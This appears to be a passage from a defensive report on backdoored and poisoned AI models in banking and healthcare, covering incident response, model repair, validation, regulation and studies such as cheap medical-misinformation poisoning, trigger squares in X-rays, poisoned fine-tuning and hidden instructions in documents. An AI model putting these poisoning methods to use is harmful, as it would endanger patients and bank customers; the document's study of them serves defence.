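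A fallback can fail for simpler reasons. Five employees may be unable to do by hand what the agent did for 3,000 customers a day, or the older system may use the same corrupted data. Another model from the same provider does not help if the provider has been compromised. The bank should occasionally run a normal working day without the agent and decide beforehand which refunds can wait.

### Responding to an incident

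Suppose the supplier now announces that a release of the bank's model contains a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that replacing the model may not end the incident, and recommends cutting off the agent's access even before anyone has found the trigger. The bank could respond as follows:

1. Stop or isolate the agent. Block its outside connections, freeze its queued actions and make shared storage read-only. Copy the server's memory and disks before restarting anything, because a restart can erase evidence of tampering.
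2. Find every system that uses the release, including fine-tuned copies, trial projects and other vendors' products. The AIBOM should make this a search and not an investigation.
3. Revoke the agent's passwords, keys and tokens all at once, which Trivy's developers failed to do. If someone may already be using stolen credentials, this step comes first.
4. Return to an approved version from before the fault, and check its hash. Rebuild the agent's stored memories and search indexes from original records, and stop other agents from copying contaminated material back.
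5. Review the decisions that the faulty release made or influenced.
6. Notify affected customers, the supplier and any regulator that requires a report. Keep a timeline of what staff knew and decided.
7. Restore the service in stages, starting with a small share of requests that people check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends turning each incident into a test for later versions.

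Reviewing past decisions may take the longest. If the agent issued 60,000 refunds while running the faulty release, staff can't reopen them all. They should start with requests that contain the trigger, if anyone knows it, and then check the largest payments and those hardest to reverse. A random sample will probably miss a rare trigger, so staff should also look for features that the wrong decisions have in common. They also need to check whether any of the agent's decisions were used to train another model.

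If a hosted model is compromised, the provider has to handle part of the response. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes deployers responsible for disabling affected applications and containing compromised connections, while providers may need to retrain the model or return to a safe checkpoint. A bank using the model can't repair the provider's weights, though it can stop sending requests.

Staff need to practise the procedure. The example playbook in *AI Sandbox* (2026) includes two exercises a year and a review within 10 working days of an incident.

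### Evidence to keep beforehand

The bank can review a past decision only if it has recorded the input, the retrieved documents, the output, the exact model version, the actions the agent took and the person who approved them. CISA and its partners advise logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of staff and other software.

The bank also needs hashes of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists the base model, adapters, tokenizers, standing instructions, skills, tool descriptions, memory databases and search indexes. Investigators who compare only the model's weights could miss a change in any of the other components. Finding malicious code in a package does not show that the model has learned a backdoor.

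The logs should be kept in separate storage where nobody can overwrite them, because an intruder who controls the agent may try to edit them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns against keeping sensitive content that investigators will not need. The bank could log a customer record's number and version instead of copying the record, as long as its main database keeps old versions.

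### Whether a poisoned model can be repaired

In the TrojAI programme, research teams tried to neutralise backdoors as well as detect them. Reese and colleagues measure success by fidelity, the proportional fall in the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that remains. If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model without a backdoor, only the accuracy counts. Losing accuracy in such models matters because a deployer may apply a repair without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

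The table compares three methods on image classifiers:

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, which removes some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning seriously damaged clean models and still left the attack working about a quarter of the time. The other two methods did much better, but they leave the backdoor in place and rely on an extra network that has to keep running alongside the model. This network compares the model's activity on each new input with its activity on 300 reference images. Reese and colleagues trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, so the results provide little evidence about language models. Elsewhere,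 they give the best method's fidelity as 0.94. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

Further training on clean data is the easiest repair, but it is unreliable. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor using three mixtures of data. All three versions worked almost perfectly at first, then faded at different rates during clean training, and the team could not explain the pattern. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning cut the effectiveness of ordinary backdoors by 50% to 70%, while one designed to persist kept over 99% of its effect.

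Targeted unlearning trains a model to ignore a particular trigger, and it works well if the deployer knows the trigger. Removing one backdoor can sometimes remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on six language models with about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In one model, teaching it to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed a separate trigger for French. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect, so the model was not simply forgetting. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived almost unchanged when the team removed other kinds.

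A defender could use this effect against an unknown backdoor by planting a second one and then removing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in 115 experiments on an agent model with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor by itself erased the original about 56% of the time. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. After the team removed the second backdoor, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

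These results are promising, with 35 successes and five failures, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't tell whether a repair has worked. Planting several original backdoors together made them harder to erase, and the second backdoor alone removed only about 36% of them. Even after a successful repair, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the model's internal activity, and it is unclear whether later training could revive the behaviour.

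Other unlearning methods start from the poisoned training examples and try to remove their influence without retraining the whole model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concluded that these methods were not "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that the methods' success varied greatly with the type of attack.

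Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch can also fail if some of the poisoned data remains. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed even when the defender had found and deleted 80% of the manipulated examples. The 250-document result suggests why. If an attacker planted 1,500 poisoned documents and a developer found 80% of them, the remaining 300 could be enough to restore the backdoor. One unlearning method in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* removed a simple backdoor even when the defender had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. Unlearning can therefore sometimes work better than retraining, but a deployer can't rely on it.

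Replacing a compromised model is safer than repairing it if nobody knows the trigger, if the developer may not have found all the poisoned data, or if a wrong answer could injure someone. The new model should use a different base model or come from a checkpoint made before the poisoning, and should go through the full acceptance test. A bank that has traced every bad record in a small credit model can reasonably retrain it. A repaired language model might keep a service running under tight limits while the deployer arranges a replacement.

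### Contract terms

Much of this depends on the supplier's cooperation, which is easiest to secure before signing the contract.

| Term | What to ask for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance warning of changes to the weights, serving software, filters or built-in instructions | Testing before staff rely on the new version |
| Notice of incidents | A report within a fixed number of hours of discovering a compromise | Isolating the component quickly |
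| Provenance records | The base model, datasets, later training and subcontractors for each release | Finding affected systems and checking whether two models are independent |
| Audit rights | An inspection, or a recent independent audit that covers the model as well as the data centre | Checking the supplier's statements |
| Version retention | Access to the approved version for a fixed period after its successor appears | Returning to a known version |
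| Exit | Usable copies of logs, settings and fine-tuning data, and help with the move | Replacing the supplier |

CISA and its partners say the operator should control when AI features are on. They also want vendors to report any sign that a product can give improper advice, even if nobody has attacked it.

Companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so it is hard to find out which large providers refuse these terms, but their public conduct gives some indication. Anthropic regularly retires old models, so it is unlikely to retain a version indefinitely. xAI and Midjourney have low transparency scores, which suggests that a buyer may struggle to get provenance records from them. Neither fact shows what a provider would agree to for a very large customer.

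A small hospital has little power to negotiate, but it can buy jointly with other hospitals or through an organisation that has already agreed better terms. It can accept an existing audit report in place of its own inspection. If a provider won't promise to announce changes to its model, the hospital can run test prompts daily to detect them, though these will miss some. It could also keep its own copy of an open-weight model, which would let it retain the version it uses but make it responsible for security. If it still couldn't recover from a failure, it should use the model only for work where staff can easily correct mistakes.

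### Building an assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the argument for the claim and the evidence that supports the argument. It shows reviewers which conclusions depend on which test or document, and where something is missing. An invented hospital could write this for its X-ray triage model:

We claim that a hidden fault in the triage model will not make an urgent scan wait more than four hours for a radiologist. The model can reorder the queue but cannot remove a scan, and separate software moves any scan that has waited three hours to the top. Radiologists can also work in order of arrival without the model. On 9 November 2026, we tried to delete scans using the model's credentials, and the system refused every attempt. We then put 500 test scans in the worst possible order, and the software moved each one to the top at three hours. On Sunday 15 November,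 staff worked without the model and no scan waited more than two hours. Weekdays bring about four times as many scans, and we have not tested whether radiologists can keep up if many scans reach the three-hour limit together. Until we hold a weekday drill on 8 December, we make this claim for weekends only, and a radiologist will check the whole weekday queue every hour. The head of radiology is responsible for closing this gap in our testing.

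The argument holds even if the model has a backdoor, but only if enough radiologists are available. On a busy Monday, a backdoor that reversed the queue could send hundreds of scans to the top at once, and urgent patients would still wait even though the software had followed its rule correctly. If the drill shows that staff can't keep up, the hospital will have to add radiologists, stop using the model on weekdays or claim a longer waiting time.

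## Finance: model validation and dependence on shared suppliers

Banks were checking models long before they bought any from AI companies. In model validation, experts examine a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened and advise whether the bank should use it. Banks developed the practice to catch honest mistakes, such as a forecast based on too few years of data, so it is less effective at detecting tampering. It also works better when the bank learns the right answer within a day than when that takes several years.

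### How a failure would show

A fault in a credit-scoring model can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a backdoor raises the score of any applicant who names a particular employer. The bank sees nothing wrong until those borrowers stop paying, perhaps a year later. It may then notice that 40 of the borrowers who defaulted had named the same small company. A fault that lowers scores is even harder to find, because the bank has no repayment history for the people it rejects.

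Fraud detection gives quicker feedback. Some victims will complain within days or weeks if a model approves fraudulent payments, and honest customers will complain almost immediately if it blocks them.

Banks also use language models to read payslips, contracts and company accounts. A model might get an income figure wrong or leave an important clause out of a summary. An employee can check an answer against the document the same day, but banks use the model because nobody has time to read every document. Whoever supplies a payslip can also hide instructions to the model in it. A useful safeguard is to compare the income figure with a record the applicant didn't supply, such as salary payments into their account.

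### Fraud labels

A fraud model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine, and those labels often depend on whether a customer disputed the payment. The labels can be wrong because some customers dispute purchases they really made, and some victims don't notice a small theft or are too embarrassed to report it.

Criminals can also influence the labels deliberately. If they control both the paying and the receiving account, nobody will dispute the payments between them, so the bank will record those payments as genuine. With enough of them, the next version of the model may learn to treat similar payments as safe. This is data poisoning, but nobody has broken into anything, so hashes and access controls don't prevent it.

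Wrong labels distort the bank's tests too. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 1 million payments are fraudulent. Customers report 700 of them and dispute 200 genuine payments, so the bank labels 900 payments as fraud. A perfect model would flag exactly the 1,000 fraudulent payments. Measured against the labels, it would appear to catch only 78% of fraud (700 of 900), and 30% of its alarms would look false (300 of 1,000). A worse model that had learned which payments customers tend to dispute could get a better score.

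A bank should keep disputes separate from confirmed fraud in its label records, and wait until most disputes over recent payments have arrived before training a model on them.

Levine and Feizi's voting method could limit any one customer's influence on the model. The bank would assign payments to slices by paying account, so all of an account's payments train only one of the voting models. Ten added accounts could then change at most ten votes, however many payments they made. A criminal with hundreds of accounts could still defeat this method, so its protection also depends on how carefully the bank checks new customers.

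### The parts of model validation

The main US guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13.

The agencies describe validation in terms of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. They also call for "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts throughout a model's life. The guidance does not discuss deliberate tampering, but each kind of work can reveal some of it:

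| Work | What the bank does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reviews the design, assumptions, choice of data and developer's tests | Unsuitable or untraceable data | Poisoned examples in data that looks suitable |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares answers with real events | Lower accuracy; serious errors with something in common | Fraud that nobody reported; triggers absent from past cases |
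| Ongoing monitoring | Looks for changes in customers, products, markets and data | Drift; a change in the vendor's model | A fault that was there when the bank approved the model |
| Effective challenge | Has independent experts question the work and get it changed | Skipped checks and convenient assumptions | Faults that leave no sign in the evidence |

Effective challenge requires reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. Analysts lack independence if their bonuses depend on the launch date, and they lack standing if managers can ignore them.

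The agencies advise matching the amount of work to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on it. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it considers immaterial. It would normally validate a model before first use, but in an urgent case it may use the model before validating it if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

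### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced the agencies' 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the OCC's examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The 2011 guidance had no size threshold, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models.

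The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. If a bank skips independent review, its examiner may therefore not object until the model has caused serious trouble.

SR 26-2 covers conventional machine-learning models, such as one that scores payments for fraud, but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that summarises loan contracts. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised this approach for leaving bankers to resolve many AI concerns themselves. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had asked regulators the previous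 October to clarify how the older guidance applied to AI, and it preferred modest changes over an overhaul.

In April, the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

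The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so bank staff who search for "AI" may miss it. Examiners may classify a system by the harm it could do and how much it can do by itself, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

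Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring both is more useful against backdoors than monitoring averages alone, but the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

Smaller banks may face questions about AI from state examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

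### Validating a bought fraud model

A bank remains responsible for a model it buys. US regulators proposed new guidance on third parties on 11 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would still be liable for what their providers do in regulated banking. The guidance would replace the 2023 version and, like that version, would not be binding. The regulators extended the deadline for comments to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They also said that the companies that run banks' core systems are sometimes not very transparent with the banks (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026).

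Suppose a US bank with $80 billion in assets wants to buy a fraud model. The vendor trained it on payments pooled from many banks and won't share that data with anyone. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that vendors may keep their code, data and methods private. The agencies still advise the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results.

The bank's validators first ask questions the vendor can answer without revealing any payments: which countries, dates and types of payment the data covers, who labelled it and how long the vendor waited for disputes. The vendor answers these but won't explain how it checks labels supplied by other banks, and the validators record the refusal.

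They then run the model on 2 million of the bank's own payments. The bank has contributed data to the vendor's pool, so they use only payments made after the vendor finished training. They wait 90 days for disputes, by which time the bank knows of 2,000 frauds among these payments.

The validators set the model to flag 10,000 payments, or 0.5% of the total. It catches 1,560 of the known frauds (78%), while the bank's current model catches 1,400 when it flags the same number of payments. The vendor had advertised 85%. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the shortfall, but a difference between the bank's customers and those in the vendor's data may.

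When the validators separate the results by type of payment, they find that the bought model catches 31 of 100 known frauds on a new instant-payment service, while the current model catches 62. The vendor's data may contain few instant payments, or somebody may have poisoned it. The validators can't tell which from these results, but either way the bought model is not good enough for that service.

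The validators also need to look for unreported fraud. They investigate 3,000 randomly chosen payments that the purchased model passed, and find no fraud. By the same calculation as for the hospital's scans, up to 0.1% of the passed payments could be fraudulent. That is about 2,000 payments, more than four times the 440 missed frauds the bank knows about.

The validators learn more from 500 payments that the current model scored as suspicious and the bought model scored as safe. Among these, investigators find 14 frauds with the same unusual payment reference. The validators change the reference on copies of the 14 payments and run them through the bought model again, but the scores stay low. This suggests that the reference is not a trigger, so the investigators look for something else that the payments have in common.

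The head of validation, who had no part in choosing the vendor and can refuse approval, allows the bank to use the model for everything except instant payments. A person will review any payment above $10,000 to a new payee, whatever its score. Both models will run side by side for six months, and the validators will repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes its model. In their report, the validators explain why they chose the 0.5% setting and state that they have not seen the training data and can't rule out a planted weakness.

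### Evidence for examiners

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework gives banks a more detailed checklist. The US Treasury released it on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). More than 100 financial institutions, an industry council and the Cyber Risk Institute helped develop it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

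The AI risk framework released by the US Treasury adapts NIST's voluntary AI framework into 230 control objectives on subjects including data, validation, monitoring and third-party risk. A bank first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The framework groups the controls by stage of adoption, so a bank trying out one chatbot can apply fewer controls than one that uses AI throughout its lending (Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*).

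The framework is not binding, but ZwillGen, a law firm, expects it to become a reference in examinations and contract negotiations. Lowenstein Sandler, also a law firm, notes that many controls call for named owners and evidence that can withstand an audit. A bank could still answer all 230 objectives with policy documents and know little about its models. For provenance and third parties, a reviewer could ask for evidence like this:

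| Question | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | The vendor's statement that its sources are reputable | A dated list of sources and labelling methods, signed by a named person at the vendor, with a record of what the vendor refused to disclose |
| Is the model in use the one the bank validated? | The vendor's release notes | The same hash or exact version name in the validation report and the log of each decision |
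| Could the bank continue without the supplier? | An exit clause in the contract | The dated results of a working day without the model, including the backlog |

### Many banks, one supplier

A bank can validate its own copy of a model thoroughly and still not know how many other banks use the same model. If criminals find a kind of payment that a popular fraud model misses, they can use it against every bank that bought the model. If a fault in a widely used credit score lowers some people's scores, every lender may turn them down.

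The argument for large suppliers is also strong. Besides having better security, they can train a fraud model on many banks' payments, so the model can learn a trick from one bank's data and detect it at another.

A shared model can reduce each bank's risk while making it more likely that many banks are affected at once. Suppose ten banks run separate models, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious integrity failure in a year. A supplier with better security offers them one shared model with a 0.5% chance of failure. Each bank's risk falls by three quarters, and the expected number of banks affected per year falls from 0.2 to 0.05. But the chance that at least three banks are affected in the same year rises from about 0.09% to 0.5%, and a failure of the shared model affects all ten. Separate models often share software and training data, so the real difference is probably smaller.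 Still, a bank can sensibly choose the shared model even if its supervisor would prefer more variety.

Supervisors are taking this dependence more seriously. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, and that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The article relies on unnamed sources and is better evidence of supervisors' concern than of market concentration.

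A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that firms reported. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 44% of the model providers that firms named and 73% of the cloud providers. These figures are now two years old. They also don't measure how often suppliers fail, so they can't show whether using fewer suppliers makes banks safer.

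In SR 26-2, US agencies advise banks to consider the risks of several models relying on the same data, assumptions or methods, but they exclude generative AI. The OCC's November framework covers generative AI but does not require banks to add up their AI risks, though Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's internal reports may include concentrations. A bank cannot learn from either document how many of its competitors use the same model.

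### Rules in Europe and Singapore

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and make it available to the authorities. For important functions, the register also covers key subcontractors, so supervisors can use it to find out whether products from different vendors depend on the same company. Before signing a contract for an important function, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier.

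Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European supervisors can designate a technology provider as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA also requires a financial firm to report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If a supplier took three days to tell a bank about a compromised model, the bank would have little chance of reporting the incident promptly.

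The Monetary Authority of Singapore, by contrast, proposed guidelines in November 2025 specifically for AI, including generative models and agents. Firms would list their AI systems and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply controls throughout each system's life, including controls on third-party AI. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. The US agencies, however, have promised not to criticise banks simply for departing from SR 26-2.

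DORA is stronger on suppliers and the Singapore proposal covers models in more detail, but neither guarantees that supervisors will notice when many banks download the same open-weight model. DORA's register covers contracts for continuing services, and a bank that downloads free weights and runs them on its own machines probably has no such contract with the publisher. The bank's AIBOM would list the model, but supervisors would have to collect those lists from many banks to find the shared dependence.

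## Healthcare: poisoned medical knowledge and local validation

A language model can give dangerous medical advice without any trigger if enough of its training text was wrong. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues investigated how little false text this takes.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

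The team used The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, and chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, the dataset contained more than 14 million references to these topics. Most came from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, which an outsider can't easily alter, but a significant share came from Common Crawl, which may include anyone's web page.

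GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 false articles in the style of medical research for each topic under attack. A batch of 50,000 articles cost less than $100. The team then trained models from scratch, replacing some of the normal training text with these articles. In six models with 1.3 billion parameters, the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. Reviewers read hundreds of passages from the models and found more harmful content, including on medical topics that the team had not attacked.

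The team then lowered the dose, using misinformation about vaccines. The smallest dose was 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8% (Tangermann, *Poison the AI Well*, quoting the study). More than 7% of the resulting model's answers contained incorrect information. The evidence is weakest at this dose. Carew's summary of the study for physicians gives a P value of 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a rise this large in about 4% of such experiments.

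The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which consist largely of exam-style questions.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, costing under $100 in total. They assumed that the attacker would have to poison the same share of a larger dataset. Souly and colleagues' later work on backdoors suggests that fewer articles might be enough, though they did not test false medical claims. The $100 covers only writing the articles, because Alber and colleagues put them directly into the training data. If an attacker used web comments instead, and Graf and colleagues' estimate held, placing 2,000 articles would require commenting on about 1.5 million pages.

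Three attempts to repair the models after training did not significantly reduce the harm. The team instructed a model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, nobody had trained these models to follow instructions, so the first two repairs might work better on a commercial assistant.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

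The team also built a filter for the models' answers. GPT-4 breaks each answer into simple statements, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". The filter looks for the closest match to each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. If the graph doesn't support a statement, the filter flags the answer. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%.

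The filter would be much less useful in a hospital's everyday work than in the test. About 80% of the passages it flagged in the test were harmful, but the precision, recall and accuracy figures in the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* imply that about 70% of all the test passages were harmful, and that the filter flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If 7% of a hospital model's answers were harmful, about nine in ten warnings would be false alarms. The filter would also flag correct advice about a new drug until somebody added the drug to the database.

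### Later evidence on false facts

Alber and colleagues used one dataset and models of up to 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Later studies have tested parts of their argument but have not repeated the experiment on a leading commercial model.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of tests. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick capitals in a guessing game. The false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements, but accuracy in the game fell by up to 26.4 points because the models also made other mistakes. Some models that gave the right capital when asked directly still led to wrong choices in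 the game. A hospital should therefore test the decision it cares about, such as the dose for a particular patient, as well as the medical facts behind it.

The same study also shows, however, that fine-tuning can lower benchmark scores without any poisoning. Training one model on false statements about the spleen lowered its score on a general exam by 8 points. Training it on true statements lowered the score by almost as much, a difference of 0.2 points.

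The smallest effective dose also depends on the model and the attack. In *Poisoning the Genome*, models trained on DNA sequences showed no sign of a backdoor until poison made up about 0.35% of their training data, 350 times the smallest dose in the vaccine experiment (0.001%). The vaccine result is good evidence that small doses can matter, but 0.001% isn't a threshold for medical AI in general.

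### Poisoned images, records and fine-tuning data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a medical image model by poisoning very few training images. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) added a small white square to about 47 of 4,708 chest X-rays and changed their labels. The resulting model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 98.9% of new X-rays with the square. Its accuracy on X-rays without the square was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for a model trained on unpoisoned data. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so the result may not carry over to full-size scans.

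A standard detection method that looks for a small cluster of unusual images within each class found 99.6% of the poisoned X-rays. It found none in a set of everyday photographs, 10% of which were poisoned. The attacker had moved 5,000 poisoned images into a class that normally had about 5,000, so the poisoned images were no longer a minority of that class. Hospitals that use this method should know that it can fail when a larger share of the data is poisoned.

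*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied an even smaller dataset, with 32 images per class, 5% of them poisoned. The attacker leaves the main model unchanged and poisons a small set of learned values, called a prompt, that adapts it to a task. Some of these backdoors still worked when the researchers moved the prompt to a different medical model, though this varied by model and dataset. Training a new prompt on a few clean images weakened the backdoor more consistently than blurring or compressing the scans. Hospitals should check a downloaded prompt as carefully as they would check a model.

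Hospitals sometimes use federated learning to train a shared model without exchanging patient data. *Secure yet fragile* reports that compromised participants planted backdoors that worked up to 100% of the time on one set of tissue images, while one training method resisted the attack completely on another dataset. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in a text model that uses intensive-care notes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital.

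In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned commercial and open-weight models on 1,000 patient notes with harmful answers. GPT-4o recommended a Covid-19 vaccine for 99.5% of test patients after clean fine-tuning, but for only 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. It recommended a dangerous drug combination for 0.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning and 60.2% after poisoned fine-tuning. The model with the poisoned drug advice scored 80.2% on one medical exam, compared with 80.8% for the clean model.

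Every example in the poisoned training set was harmful. The attack also had no trigger, so a pharmacist who tried a few dozen cases would probably have noticed it. Even without fine-tuning, a hidden instruction placed before the user's question cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88.1% to 6.5%. A hospital buying a finished assistant should therefore ask to see the vendor's standing instructions.

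In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI. That range combines very different models and attacks, and Tamang needed fewer samples. The paper's eight hospital scenarios are hypothetical, as is its estimate that detection would commonly take six to 12 months. Its more useful point is that technicians and records staff add data as part of their jobs, so one of them could poison a model without breaking into any system. Privacy rules can also make it harder to spot a pattern by comparing records across patients or hospitals.

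### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have much better evidence about models that fail without being attacked. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

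In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about one alert in eight was correct. In only 7% of all sepsis cases did the model identify sepsis that clinicians had missed, which is when an alert is most useful. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the same figure.

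Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had used billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so an alert after that point adds little.

The model's weak performance was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

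In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can be trained on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at all four. This time, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to the independent ones.

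The right alert threshold still varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Even with the right thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

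### What US regulators check

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart rhythms. It must also work with ordinary medical information, advise health professionals rather than patients, and let those professionals independently review the reasons for its advice.

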